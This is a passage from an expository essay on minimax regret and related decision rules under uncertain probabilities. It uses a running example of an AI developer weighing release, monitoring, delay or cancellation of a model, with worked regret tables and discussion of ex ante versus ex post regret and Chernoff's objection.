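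Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, derive this rule for a doctor choosing between surveillance and aggressive treatment, and credit it to earlier work by Manski. Regret is greatest for surveillance when the probability of illness is highest, and for treatment when it is lowest. They assume that treatment changes how badly the patient suffers, not whether the illness occurs, whereas the developer's precautions change the probability of catastrophe itself. The same algebra applies because each precaution changes that probability by a known proportion. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calculates thresholds both for treatments that change the severity of an illness and for treatments that change its probability. When treatment always prevents the disease, the doctor compares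 the threshold with the probability of illness under surveillance, much as the developer uses the risk of the unchanged model.

The midpoint of the developer's interval is 5.05%. If monitoring were the only alternative to release, the break-even probability would be 1% and the developer would monitor, because the maximum regret would be 4.5 from monitoring and 45 from releasing. If cancelling were the only alternative, the break-even probability would be 3.5% and the developer would cancel, because the maximum regret would be 34 from cancelling and 65 from releasing.

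On the logarithmic scale described earlier, the middle of the interval from 0.1% to 10% is the geometric mean, 1%. At that value releasing and monitoring both have an expected loss of 10, so a developer who used it would have no reason to prefer either. Minimax regret uses the ordinary midpoint because expected losses rise in proportion to *p*, and regrets depend on differences in *p*, not ratios. The lower end therefore has little effect here, since reducing it tenfold, to 0.01%, moves the midpoint only from 5.05% to 5.005%.

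On larger menus, treating the midpoint as the developer's real estimate can select an action that does not minimise maximum regret. In the running example the two methods agree, since delay also has the lowest expected loss at the midpoint of 5.05%. But if the upper end were 9.8%, the midpoint would be 4.95%, where monitoring has a slightly lower expected loss than delay (29.75 against 29.85). Monitoring's maximum regret would still be larger (19 against 14.3), so the developer should still delay. The methods disagree because, at the upper end, the developer measures the regret of both actions against cancelling, an option that a direct comparison of monitoring and delay leaves out.

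*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives an example in which no assignment of probabilities to the scenarios would lead to the action that minimises maximum regret. So although a developer with two options behaves as if *p* were at the midpoint, a developer with more options may choose an action that no estimate of *p* would lead to.

Manski (2022) points out in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that when there are two actions, each has its maximum regret somewhere in the region where the other is better. This holds for other credal sets as well as intervals. In a related case, Manski considers two treatments whose average benefits lie within separate bounds. The regret of choosing treatment A is largest when A's benefit is at its lower bound and B's is at its upper bound. Minimising maximum regret then means choosing the treatment whose bounds have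 the higher midpoint. In this case, a single probability of illness no longer determines how both treatments perform, and a similar complication arises when a developer's precautions might backfire.

### When caution can raise the risk

So far, each value of *p* has determined the risk under all four actions, and delaying or cancelling has always reduced it. Now suppose one adviser thinks that a less careful rival will take the developer's place if it holds back. On this view, *p* is 5% and monitoring still halves it, but delaying or cancelling raises the risk of catastrophe to 6%. The expected loss is then 15 + 60 = 75 for delaying and 35 + 60 = 95 for cancelling.

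The developer cannot rule out this distribution, so they add it to the credal set, along with its mixtures with the distributions already there. Because of convexity, the mixtures don't need to be checked separately, and the calculation needs only one more extreme point.

| Action | Expected loss with the rival | Regret with the rival | Regret at *p* = 0.1% | Regret at *p* = 10% | Maximum regret |
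|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 50 | 20 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Add monitoring | 30 | 0 | 4.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Delay for safety work | 75 | 45 | 14.3 | 10 | 45 |
| Cancel | 95 | 65 | 34 | 0 | 65 |

Monitoring now has the smallest maximum regret, so the developer switches from delaying the release to releasing with monitoring. The maximum regret of delaying has risen from 14.3 to 45. Cancelling, which once seemed to guarantee a loss of at most 35, now has a maximum regret as large as that of releasing the model with no precautions.

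The decision can switch even if, after the rival responds, delay still leaves the risk lower than an unchanged release would. With *p* at 5%, delay's regret exceeds monitoring's maximum of 20 once the risk after a delay is above 3.5%. At that threshold, delay still reduces the risk by 30%, compared with the 70% that the developer originally assumed. The developer therefore mainly needs to estimate how much of delay's benefit a rival could undo. Evidence on that, such as how competitors responded to earlier delays, may be easier to find than evidence on whether holding back would be harmful overall.

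The rival also changes which distribution is worst when the developer looks only at expected loss. In the original interval, releasing, monitoring and delaying had their highest expected losses at *p* = 10%, and cancelling had an expected loss of 35 throughout, so 10% was a worst case for every action. Once the rival is included, releasing and monitoring still have their highest expected losses, 100 and 55, at 10%, but delaying and cancelling have theirs, 75 and 95, when the rival steps in.

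A decision maker who judges each action by its worst expected result, as under maxmin expected utility, therefore also has to look for the worst distribution separately for each action. Minimax regret can require this in simpler problems, including ones where a higher *p* is never better for any action. When precautions can backfire, a safety team may have no single worst case to prepare for under either measure.

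## Two ways to measure regret when probabilities are uncertain

The calculation that led the developer to delay compared each action with the best choice for someone who knew *p*. Savage's original definition compared it with the best choice for someone who knew the state, and this version also extends to a credal set. The decision maker works out an action's regret in each state and averages these regrets with a distribution from the set:

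ex post regret of an action under a distribution = the sum, over all states, of (probability of the state × regret of the action in that state).

For each action, the decision maker then finds the distribution that makes this average largest, and chooses the action whose largest average is smallest. Halpern and Leung call this rule minimax expected regret. They credit its axioms, the basic principles from which it follows, to Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) and Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011).

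### The developer's choice with two states

The simplest division has two states. In the catastrophic state, which has probability *p*, an unchanged release would cause a catastrophe, and in the other state it would not. In the catastrophic state, monitoring leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe and delay leaves 30%. If these chances are known, the developer can use expected losses within the state. Halpern and Leung allow this by letting an action's result in a state be a lottery with known odds. The loss in the catastrophic state is then 5 + 500 = 505 for monitoring and 315 for delay, compared with 1,000 for releasing and 35 for cancelling. In the other state, the loss is only the action's cost.

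| Action | Regret if release is safe | Regret if release is catastrophic | Average at *p* = 0.1% | Average at *p* = 10% | Maximum ex post regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 0 | 965 | 1.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Add monitoring | 5 | 470 | 5.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Delay for safety work | 15 | 280 | 15.3 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Cancel | 35 | 0 | 35.0 | 31.5 | 35.0 |

Cancelling has the smallest maximum regret, so the developer cancels. The developer would have delayed under the ex ante version, even though the costs, evidence and credal set are the same.

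Delay's ex ante regret was largest when the probability of catastrophe was 0.1%, where the safety work was probably unnecessary. Its ex post regret is largest at the other end of the interval, 10%. Someone who knew that the release would be catastrophic would cancel it and do 280 units better than by delaying. At 10%, this contributes 28 of delay's 41.5 units of ex post regret.

### Why ex post regret is never smaller

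Write *L*(*a*, *s*) for the loss of action *a* in state *s*, and *L*(*a*, *P*) for its expected loss under distribution *P*. Averaging the regrets gives

ex post regret = *L*(*a*, *P*) − sum over *s* of *P*(*s*) × [min over *b* of *L*(*b*, *s*)].

Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, write it the same way in terms of payoffs, as the average of the best payoffs minus the decision maker's own expected payoff. Ex ante regret subtracts the lowest expected loss of any single action instead. The difference between the two is therefore

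ex post − ex ante = [min over *b* of *L*(*b*, *P*)] − sum over *s* of *P*(*s*) × [min over *b* of *L*(*b*, *s*)].

This difference is never negative, because using the best action in each state cannot be worse on average than using one action in every state. Decision analysts call it the expected value of perfect information, because it is the most anyone should pay to learn the state before acting.

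Ex post regret exceeds ex ante regret by an amount that depends on the distribution but not on the action. At the low end of the interval, *p* = 0.1%, the difference is 1 − 0.035, or 0.965. At the high end, *p* = 10%, it is 35 − 3.5, or 31.5. Switching to ex post regret therefore makes the high end matter much more to the decision, which counts against delay and in favor of cancelling.

### When the two versions agree

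If the credal set contains only one distribution, the difference is constant, so it cannot change the ranking. Both versions then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* makes the same point about minimising expected regret and minimising expected cost.

This agreement depends on averaging the regrets unchanged. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) also describes a "smooth" model, in which the decision maker has one distribution but raises each regret to a power before averaging, so that large regrets count for more. If everyone agreed that *p* was 2%, a developer who minimised the average squared regret would cancel, even though monitoring has the lower expected loss.

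The two versions also agree if the credal set contains every possible distribution. Ex ante regret then reduces to Savage's rule, as it did for the doctor and patient. Ex post regret does too, because an average of regrets cannot exceed the largest one, and equals it when the distribution makes the state with the largest regret certain. The developer's maximum regrets would be 965, 470, 280 and 35, and it would cancel under either version.

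With two actions, it is possible to see exactly how the versions differ between these limits. As before, let a precaution cost *c* and remove *sp* of expected loss, so that it breaks even at *p*\* = *c*/*s*. Releasing the model is a mistake of *s* − *c* in the catastrophic state, and the precaution is a mistake of *c* in the safe one. Their maximum ex post regrets are *p*(high) × (*s* − *c*) and [1 − *p*(low)] × *c*. The precaution has the smaller maximum when

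*p*(high) / [1 + *p*(high) − *p*(low)] > *p*\*.

This condition replaces the midpoint rule. For the interval from 0.1% to 10%, the left side is about 9.1%, while the midpoint is 5.05%. If a precaution cost 70 units and eliminated the risk, it would break even at a risk of 7%, so the ex ante version would reject it and the ex post version would accept it. The two values are equal when the interval shrinks to a point or runs from 0% to 100%, where both are 50%.

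If even the highest estimate of *p* is small, the denominator is close to 1, and a developer using ex post regret acts almost as if the highest estimate were correct. The result is similar with all four actions, because someone who knew the state would have an average loss of only 35*p*, which runs from 0.035 to 3.5 over the interval. Subtracting this from the expected losses barely changes them, so minimising maximum ex post regret is nearly the same as minimising the worst expected loss. When a catastrophe is rare and the developer can prevent it at little loss, ex post regret therefore brings back most of the focus on worst cases that Savage wanted to avoid.

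### Whose knowledge is the fair comparison?

Savochkin (2014), in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, objects that regret measured state by state assumes the decision maker could have predicted the state. By this measure, almost everyone in America should have felt terrible regret in May 2013 for not choosing the winning numbers in a lottery with a jackpot of almost $600 million. Savochkin is concerned instead with the mistake of using the wrong probability distribution. His own rule compares each action with a safe default rather than with the best action, but his distinction between failing to predict the state and using the wrong probabilities applies here too. Releasing a model is a reasonable decision if *p* really is 0.1% and a poor one if it is 10%, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

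The lottery example does not show that minimax expected regret leads to bad choices. A player's average regret is close to the whole jackpot, because whatever numbers come up, some other ticket would have won. But everyone knows the odds, so the credal set contains only one distribution. The value of knowing the winning numbers therefore adds the same amount to the regret of every action, including not playing, and the decision depends only on expected losses. The objection matters when people dispute the odds, because the value of knowing the state then varies across the credal set and can change the decision.

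Savage's argument about juries also favours the ex ante version. An adviser who puts *p* at 10% can complain that delaying is 10 units worse than cancelling, but no adviser can complain that it is 41.5 units worse than what the developer should have done, since none claims to know whether the catastrophe will happen. If the rule is meant to avoid decisions that any adviser considers a serious mistake, it should measure each mistake using that adviser's own probability.

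But a single release may not have a "true" *p*. A doctor can observe how often similar patients become ill, whereas the developer releases this model only once. Suppose a catastrophe depends on whether the model has a hidden flaw. Someone who understood the model completely would know the state, and the developer might have found the flaw with better tests. Comparing the developer with that person is therefore fairer than comparing a lottery player with someone who foresaw the numbers. If the danger comes mostly from what strangers will do with the model, no test could have revealed the state, and it is more reasonable to compare the developer with someone who knew only *p*.

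The axioms give some support to the ex post version. Renou and Schlag study firms that do not know what prices their competitors will set. They treat the competitors' actual choices as the states, and argue against using the probabilities of those choices instead. The axioms assume that an action's outcome in one state could be changed without affecting its outcomes in the others. This assumption fails if the values of *p* are the states, because increasing the loss from a catastrophe increases the expected loss of releasing the model at every value of *p*. The ex ante version therefore cannot rely on these axioms, although the argument about juries does not need them.

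Ex ante regret seems the better measure for a developer whose advisers disagree about *p*, because it addresses that disagreement. If they instead disagree about a fact that someone could check before the release, there is a good case for including that fact in the state.

### How finely to divide the states

The two-state table counts someone as fully informed if they know whether an unchanged release would be catastrophic, even if they don't know whether monitoring or safety work would prevent the catastrophe. Suppose they know this too. If the unchanged release would be catastrophic, there is a 50% chance that monitoring would be enough, a 20% chance that monitoring would fail but a delay would work, and a 30% chance that only cancelling would work. These figures match the effects assumed so far. The lowest available losses in the three cases are 5, 15 and 35, with a probability-weighted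 average of 16. Without the extra knowledge, the lowest available loss was 35.

Each action's ex post regret rises by 19*p*, or at most 1.9 units. The maximum regrets become 98.4, 53.4, 43.4 and about 35, so the developer still cancels. But if the upper end of the interval were 7.3%, describing the same risks in more detail would make the developer switch from delaying to cancelling. With two states, the maximum regret would be 34.3 for delaying and 35.0 for cancelling. With four, it would be 35.7 for delaying and still about 35.0 for cancelling.

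Dividing a state can raise an action's ex post regret but never lower it, because the action is then compared with the choice of someone who knows more. Combining states has the opposite effect. If the developer treats each value of *p* as a state and everything else as known chance, Savage's rule gives the ex ante version. Choosing between the two definitions therefore means choosing which unknowns to treat as states and which to treat as chance.

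Choosing when to measure regret raises the same problem. Hayashi describes an investor whose stock has fallen by 7 and will next either rise by 11 or fall by 9. If he keeps it, he ends up with either a gain of 4 or a loss of 16. Not selling at the start looks like a mistake after the first fall, but it will have been right if the stock then rises. Hayashi measures regret by the final outcome and notes that this may exclude regret felt along the way. A developer must likewise decide whether its states describe the first year after release or the model's whole period of use.

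*Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) instead makes regret depend on what the decision maker eventually learns. In its example, one action pays $10 in two states and $2 in a third. The action's largest regret is normally $20, because another action would have paid $30 in the second state. But someone who sees only the $10 cannot tell which of the first two states occurred, and no single alternative would have been at least as good in both. Bonanno therefore counts no regret when the payoff is $10. The action's largest regret falls to $5, in the third state, and it becomes the recommended choice.

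For the developer, this would assign no regret to cancelling, because nobody would find out whether the release would have been safe. Any other action might end in a catastrophe that the developer would know it could have avoided. The developer would therefore cancel even if that meant losing 300 units instead of 35. People may well behave like this. Bonanno cites an experiment by Larrick and Boles in which job recruits were more willing to accept a low offer if doing so meant they would never learn the value of their best alternative. But this is much less convincing as advice to a developer, since the lost benefits are just as large when nobody can measure them.

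### Which results use which definition

A minimax regret result for one version may not hold for the other. Hayashi, Stoye, Halpern and Leung, and Renou and Schlag all use ex post regret, as does *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015). Fiechtner and Blanchet's result about computational difficulty is for ex ante regret. Dominitz and Manski's midpoint rule is also for ex ante regret, and it fails for ex post regret by the two-action formula above.

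Nakharutai and colleagues use the ex ante definition, in which regret is the largest expected gain, over the credal set, from exchanging the chosen action for another. They prove that the rule never selects an action if some other action has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. This result also holds for ex post regret, because under any one distribution each definition subtracts an amount from expected loss that is the same for every action. For both definitions, it is enough to check the extreme points of the set. Ex post regret is linear in *p*, so its maximum over an interval must occur at an end.

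In *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization*, Bitar (2024) studies ex post regret when actions can vary continuously and losses are linear with uncertain coefficients. The credal set contains every distribution within a given distance of a reference distribution. Bitar proves that an action's maximum regret is its expected regret under the reference distribution plus a penalty, which equals that distance times how far the action is from the most remote available alternative. Greater uncertainty therefore favours actions nearer the middle of the available options. In the developer's case, with only four actions and an interval for *p*, ex post regret instead selects the strictest action, cancelling, so it does not always favour a compromise.

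## How far extreme estimates and the size of the loss decide the choice

The developer has only weak support for the 10% at the top of its interval, and the loss of 1,000 units is partly a value judgement. Changing either number can change the decision. With the original four actions, the choice under ex ante regret depends on the upper end of the interval as follows.

| Action chosen | Upper end, if the lower end is 0.1% | Upper end, if the lower end is zero |
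|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | up to 1.9% | up to 2% |
| Add monitoring | 1.9% to 8.9% | 2% to 9% |
| Delay for safety work | 8.9% to 18% | 9% to 18.3% |
| Cancel | above 18% | above 18.3% |

At each boundary, the laxer action's regret at the upper end equals the stricter action's regret at the lower end. For example, if the upper end is *h*, delay's regret there is 15 + 300*h* − 35. This reaches 34, the regret of cancelling at 0.1%, when *h* is 18%. Cancelling is the best action whenever *p* is above 6.7%, but a developer who thinks *p* could be as low as 0.1% cancels only if it thinks *p* could also exceed 18%.

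Moving the lower end from 0.1% to zero changes each regret there by at most 1 unit, because the expected loss from releasing the model unchanged was only 1 unit at 0.1%. A change of one percentage point matters about as much at either end, but the lower end can fall by only 0.1 points, while the upper end can rise by 90. Raising the lower end can matter more than lowering it. For example, if the developer learned that *p* was at least 3%, it would cancel once the upper end passed 11.7%.

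### One estimate against nine

Suppose the developer has ten advisers. One puts *p* at 0.1%, eight put it at 2% and one puts it at 20%. At their average of 3.6%, monitoring has the lowest expected loss. Minimising maximum regret over the whole range leads the developer to cancel, although eight advisers think cancelling is 20 units worse than monitoring. If the adviser who chose 20% resigned, the upper end of the range would fall to 2% and the developer would monitor.

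Whoever decides which high estimates are admissible therefore largely decides the outcome. A manager who wants to release the model unchanged has to exclude every estimate above 1.9%, while an opponent needs only one admissible estimate above 18%. Extremely low estimates have almost no effect. *Climate policies under climate model uncertainty*, by van der Ploeg and Rezai, adds a model based on Donald Trump's sceptical view of climate change to three established ones before working out regret policies. Adding a similar sceptic to the developer's problem, with *p* at zero, would barely move the boundaries.

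British electricity planners have faced this problem. In 2015 National Grid had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It weighed a cost of £49,000 per megawatt of new capacity against £17,000 for each megawatt-hour of demand left unmet. Minimising maximum regret across five main scenarios and 14 variations gave 47.8 gigawatts. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* shows that the two most extreme variations alone determine this figure. Changing any of the other 17 scenarios would make no difference unless it became more extreme than those two. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts expressed concern about how extreme the deciding scenarios were.

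The paper also proves that, under fairly general conditions, at most two scenarios determine the answer when the planner chooses one quantity, and at most *n* + 1 when the planner chooses *n* quantities. It concludes that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. The criticism is fair, but the developer doesn't need to know the upper end of its risk estimate precisely, because any value from 8.9% to 18% leads to delay.

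### Is the rule fixed on the worst case?

An action with a small maximum regret is close to the best available in every state. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) makes this point in response to the common complaint that minimax regret ignores everything except the worst case. Delay's maximum regret is 14.3, so whatever *p* is, no other action would have been more than 14.3 units better. The deciding case is not always the most dangerous one, since delay's maximum regret occurs where the model is almost harmless.

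This reply weakens as the interval widens. With an upper end of 20%, cancelling has the smallest maximum regret, at 34. A guarantee of coming within 34 units of the best action means little when the loss from cancelling is only 35. The rule also leaves out how plausible the deciding distribution is, and most proposed repairs are meant to include it.

### Dropping implausible distributions

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed ranking probability distributions by the weight of evidence behind them and ignoring those below a threshold. Weirich, in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, explains that the threshold depends on how much risk of excluding the correct distribution the decision maker will accept. Gärdenfors and Sahlin then maximise the worst expected utility across the remaining distributions, but a developer could apply the same filter before calculating regret. However, an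 estimate of 2% may have no better evidence behind it than one of 20%, so a strict threshold could remove both.

A more formal method is to start from a reference distribution and admit only those within a certain distance of it. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) covers several such distances, including relative entropy, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If the developer takes 2% as its reference, it monitors when the permitted relative entropy is below about 0.07, delays when it is between 0.07 and 0.26, and cancels when it is higher. Few people have any intuition about whether 0.07 or 0.26 is reasonable, so the formula mostly hides the judgement involved in choosing a limit.

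Correctly excluding an extreme estimate can still lead to a worse choice. *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) compares a certain payment of 2/3 with a bet that pays 1 if an event occurs. If the event's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the certain payment has the smaller maximum regret, 1/3 against 2/3. Narrowing the range to between 3/5 and 1 brings the bet's maximum regret below the certain payment's, which is still 1/3, so the decision maker switches to the bet. But if the true probability is 0.62, the certain payment is better. Similarly, lowering the upper end of the developer's range from 10% to 8% makes the developer switch from delay to monitoring, which is 2 units worse if *p* is really 6%. Narrowing the range is still not a mistake, because it also lowers the guaranteed limit on regret from 14.3 to 10.

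*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* suggests keeping the extreme scenarios but requiring each to be no more likely than a core scenario. If the core estimate is 2%, neither 0.1% nor 10% can have more than half the weight. The average value of *p* must then lie between 1.05% and 6%, and within that range the developer chooses to monitor. Replacing the 10% estimate with 20% would change its choice to delaying, so the highest estimate still has influence, though less than before. The requirement also gives influence to whoever chooses the core estimate.

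*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2019) uses a series of nested sets of probability distributions. The decision maker can be more confident in a statement if it holds for every distribution in a larger set. Hill's principle, from *Confidence and decision* (2013), is that higher stakes require more confidence. A developer might use the range from 1% to 5% for a routine decision, from 0.1% to 10% for a serious one, and from 0% to 20% when extinction is possible. With the losses in the example, these ranges lead to monitoring, delay and cancellation respectively. Critics most want to dismiss implausible distributions when the stakes are highest, but on this view that is when they are hardest to dismiss. Someone still has to decide how large a set each level of stakes requires.

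### Setting a standard of evidence

The developer could instead demand evidence before setting either end of the interval, but the result then depends on the burden of proof. If the developer keeps every estimate that evidence hasn't ruled out, the interval may run from 0% to 100%, and the developer cancels. If the developer accepts only estimates that evidence supports, a lack of testing can make the model look safe.

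It is better to apply the standard to the assumptions behind an estimate. In the earlier testing example, the upper end of 10% is the chance that the model will meet conditions no test reproduced. The developer would monitor if that chance were below about 9% and cancel if it were above about 18%. Unlike an adviser's unexplained 20%, that chance is something the developer can investigate, for instance by comparing its tests with records of how people use similar models.

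*Should you go with your best guess?* argues that a set of distributions with arbitrary boundaries is still less arbitrary than a single precise distribution. That seems right as a description of the developer's beliefs, but it is less reassuring as a defence of the decision, because one of those arbitrary boundaries may determine the choice.

### Proportional regret

Another repair is for the developer to use proportional regret, which divides an action's expected loss by the lowest expected loss available instead of subtracting the lowest from it. Computer scientists call a guarantee on this kind of ratio a competitive ratio.

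| Action | Ratio at *p* = 0.1% | Ratio at *p* = 10% | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Add monitoring | 5.5 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Delay for safety work | 15.3 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| Cancel | 35 | 1 | 35 |

Releasing the model unchanged has the smallest maximum ratio. By this measure, losing 5.5 units when the loss could have been 1 is a worse mistake than losing 100 when it could have been 35, although the avoidable loss is 4.5 units in the first case and 65 in the second.

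The highest estimate now has less influence, since the developer releases the model unchanged until the upper end reaches 19%, then monitors it, even if the upper end is 100%. But the lower end can now decide the choice, because if it is zero, releasing has no expected loss there. Every other action then has an infinite ratio, and the developer releases the model whatever the upper end is. *Mechanism Design for Locating a Facility under Partial Information* (2019) similarly prefers ordinary regret because the ratio is always unbounded in the problem it studies.

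The ratio also depends on costs that no decision can change. Suppose the developer has already spent 50 units on training and adds this to the loss from every action. The regrets stay the same, but the largest ratios become 1.76 for releasing, 1.24 for monitoring, 1.28 for delaying and 1.67 for cancelling. The developer now chooses monitoring because its largest ratio is the lowest.

*Procurement without Priors* (2025) defends the ratio for a buyer's problem because the ratio does not depend on scale. It also describes a formula from Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes that includes regret, the worst payoff and the ratio as special cases, depending on the weight given to the best achievable payoff. A developer could choose an intermediate weight, but would have to justify that choice too. A developer also cannot always do well on both regret and the ratio. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2015) proves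 that in a class of repeated decisions, no algorithm can guarantee both that average regret shrinks towards zero and that total cost stays within a fixed multiple of the best possible. Ordinary regret seems the better measure for catastrophes, where absolute losses matter.

### When the loss becomes very large

Expected loss depends on the product of *p* and the loss from a catastrophe, so doubling that loss has the same effect on the decision as doubling every value of *p*. If the interval stays at 0.1% to 10%, the choice changes with the size of the loss. It changes differently if the credal set includes the earlier backfire distribution, in which delaying or cancelling raises the risk from 5% to 6% because a less careful rival steps in.

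| Action chosen | Loss from catastrophe, original set | Loss from catastrophe, with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | below about 200 | below about 200 |
| Add monitoring | 200 to 890 | 200 to 2,670 |
| Delay for safety work | 890 to 1,770 | above 2,670 |
| Cancel | above 1,770 | never |

In the original set, cancelling, the strictest action, has the lowest maximum regret once the loss is large enough. Its regret cannot exceed its cost of 35, while the other actions leave some risk in place, so their regret grows with the loss. When the loss is above about 66,700 units, cancelling is the best action even at *p* = 0.1%, so the disagreement about *p* no longer affects the choice.

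Some estimates of the loss from extinction are far larger than that. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley discuss the argument that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future people from living. They object that many people reject this premise, and that policy based on it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that governments should instead rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis of present people's interests, which they think already justifies spending much more on prevention. A developer who took this approach would treat the loss from extinction as finite, so the cost of each precaution would still affect the choice.

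Once the credal set includes the rival, a very large loss no longer favours cancelling. Action costs become negligible, so the developer can measure regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability. Releasing has a maximum regret of 10 points and monitoring 5, both at *p* = 10%. Delaying and cancelling each have a maximum of 3.5, because the risk is 6% if the rival steps in and would have been 2.5% with monitoring. At any finite loss, delaying has the lower maximum regret of the two because it costs 20 units less.

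The tie depends on a guess about the rival. If cancelling raised the risk to 5.9% instead of 6%, cancelling would beat delay whenever the loss was above 20,000. With a loss of a million, a tenth of a percentage point is worth 1,000 units, almost thirty times the cost of cancelling. The developer would then be deciding based on differences much smaller than anyone can estimate.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* measures regret in probability and limits costs separately, so it does not have to put a value on catastrophe. If the developer set a limit of 20 units and ignored the rival, it would delay, because delay is the strictest action within that limit. The limit would then determine the choice as completely as the size of the loss did before.

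### Whose losses count

The thresholds in the original set also show how a company and the public can disagree while accepting the same evidence. If society would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, minimising its maximum regret leads to delay. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. A company that correctly minimises its own maximum regret will monitor if it would lose 500 units, and release the model unchanged if it would lose only 150.

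Precautions also cost society and the company different amounts. If the developer cancels, a competitor may serve the same customers, so society may lose less than the company does. If cancelling cost society 20 units rather than 35, it would minimise society's maximum regret, provided the competitor's model brought no risk of its own. But customers may also gain more from a model than the company earns from it, in which case society loses more than the company.

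Making the company liable for the full damage would only partly help. A bankrupt company cannot pay, and after extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Even a developer that counted the full loss of 1,000 units would release the model unchanged if it believed that *p* could not exceed 1.5%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites a related result by Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) that taxes are insufficient when developers hold different beliefs about the risk.

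Shulman and Thornley point out that competing companies may cut corners, and that those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy, a problem known as the winner's curse. Suppose ten companies could each release a similar model. Nine have risk estimates that go up to 10% and delay, while the tenth has estimates that go up to only 1.5% and releases. The highest admissible estimate largely decides each company's choice, so whether anyone releases such a model without precautions depends on the company whose highest estimate is lowest.

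## Why adding an option can change the choice

Regret depends on the best action available, so adding an option can change every action's regret. Many decision theorists want a rule to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option the decision maker would not choose should not affect the choice among the others. Minimax regret violates this condition in the running example.

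Suppose the developer first considers only monitoring and delay. At *p* = 0.1%, delay is 9.8 units worse than monitoring. At 10%, monitoring is 10 units worse than delay, so delay has the smaller maximum regret.

| Menu | Lowest expected loss at 0.1% | Lowest expected loss at 10% | Maximum regret of monitoring | Maximum regret of delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and delay | 5.5 | 45 | 10 | 9.8 | Delay |
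| With release unchanged | 1 | 45 | 10 | 14.3 | Monitoring |
| With cancel | 5.5 | 35 | 20 | 10 | Delay |
| With both | 1 | 35 | 20 | 14.3 | Delay |

Adding the option to release unchanged lowers the benchmark at 0.1% from 5.5 to 1, which adds 4.5 units to the regret of both delay and monitoring there. Delay has its maximum regret at 0.1%, so its maximum rises to 14.3. Monitoring has its maximum at 10%, where releasing unchanged is the worst option and does not change the benchmark. Monitoring's maximum therefore stays the same and is now lower than delay's, so the developer switches from delay to monitoring. The new option causes this switch even though the developer rejects it for its maximum regret of 55.

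Adding cancel as well lowers the benchmark at 10% from 45 to 35. Monitoring's maximum regret doubles to 20. Delay's regret at 10% rises only from 0 to 10, which is still below its regret of 14.3 at the other end of the range. The developer therefore goes back to delay and rejects cancelling, whose maximum regret is 34. Adding the unchanged release moves the choice from delay to monitoring whenever delay costs between about 12.9 and 15.1 units, so that switch does not depend on the near tie at the start.

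Ex post regret has the same weakness. In Halpern and Leung's cupcake example, the robot minimises its maximum regret by stopping to count the damage. When they add an option with twice the gains and losses of carrying on, the robot rejects the new option but now prefers carrying on to counting.

Someone who judged each action by its worst expected loss would compare 55 for monitoring with 45 for delay, whatever other actions were available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) draws the same contrast for a player who gives an opponent's move a probability between 0.25 and 1. Under minimax regret, three of the player's four actions tie, but if one of the three becomes unavailable, the other two no longer tie. Under maxmin expected utility, removing an action never changes the order of the rest.

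### Chernoff's objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this behaviour in 1954. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, quotes Chernoff calling the objection "very serious" and saying he feels that an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others. Manski notes that Chernoff gives no further argument. Chernoff appeals to intuition without showing that the behaviour does harm.

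The intuition that a new option should not change the choice between the existing ones is strong, though. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates it with a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have a duck instead of a chicken. Savage agreed that a rule that behaves like this cannot be picking out the best action, but replied that nobody he knew claimed it did. He saw minimax regret as a rule of thumb for situations where people cannot say what "best" means because they have no usable probabilities.

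There is also a practical harm when a committee compares options two at a time. Suppose three advisers have different probability distributions, and three safety plans have these expected losses:

| Plan | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Adviser 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret selects B over A because B is at most 10 units worse than A, while A could be 20 units worse than B. For the same reason, it selects C over B and A over C. A chair who compares A with B first, and then the winner with C, ends up with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* gives a similar cycle.

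A developer's choices between pairs of actions cannot form such a cycle if the credal set is only an interval for *p*. Each choice then depends on the two actions' expected losses at the midpoint of the interval, and those losses put all the actions in a single ranking. Cycles become possible once the set has a third extreme point, such as a distribution for a rival's response.

### Milnor's comparison

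Perhaps every rule has a defect of this kind. The mathematician John Milnor compared the leading rules by the axioms they satisfy. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, set out an early version, and he published the better-known one in 1954. A game against nature is a table with a row for each action and a column for each state, where no opponent is choosing the state. Three of his axioms show what is at stake:

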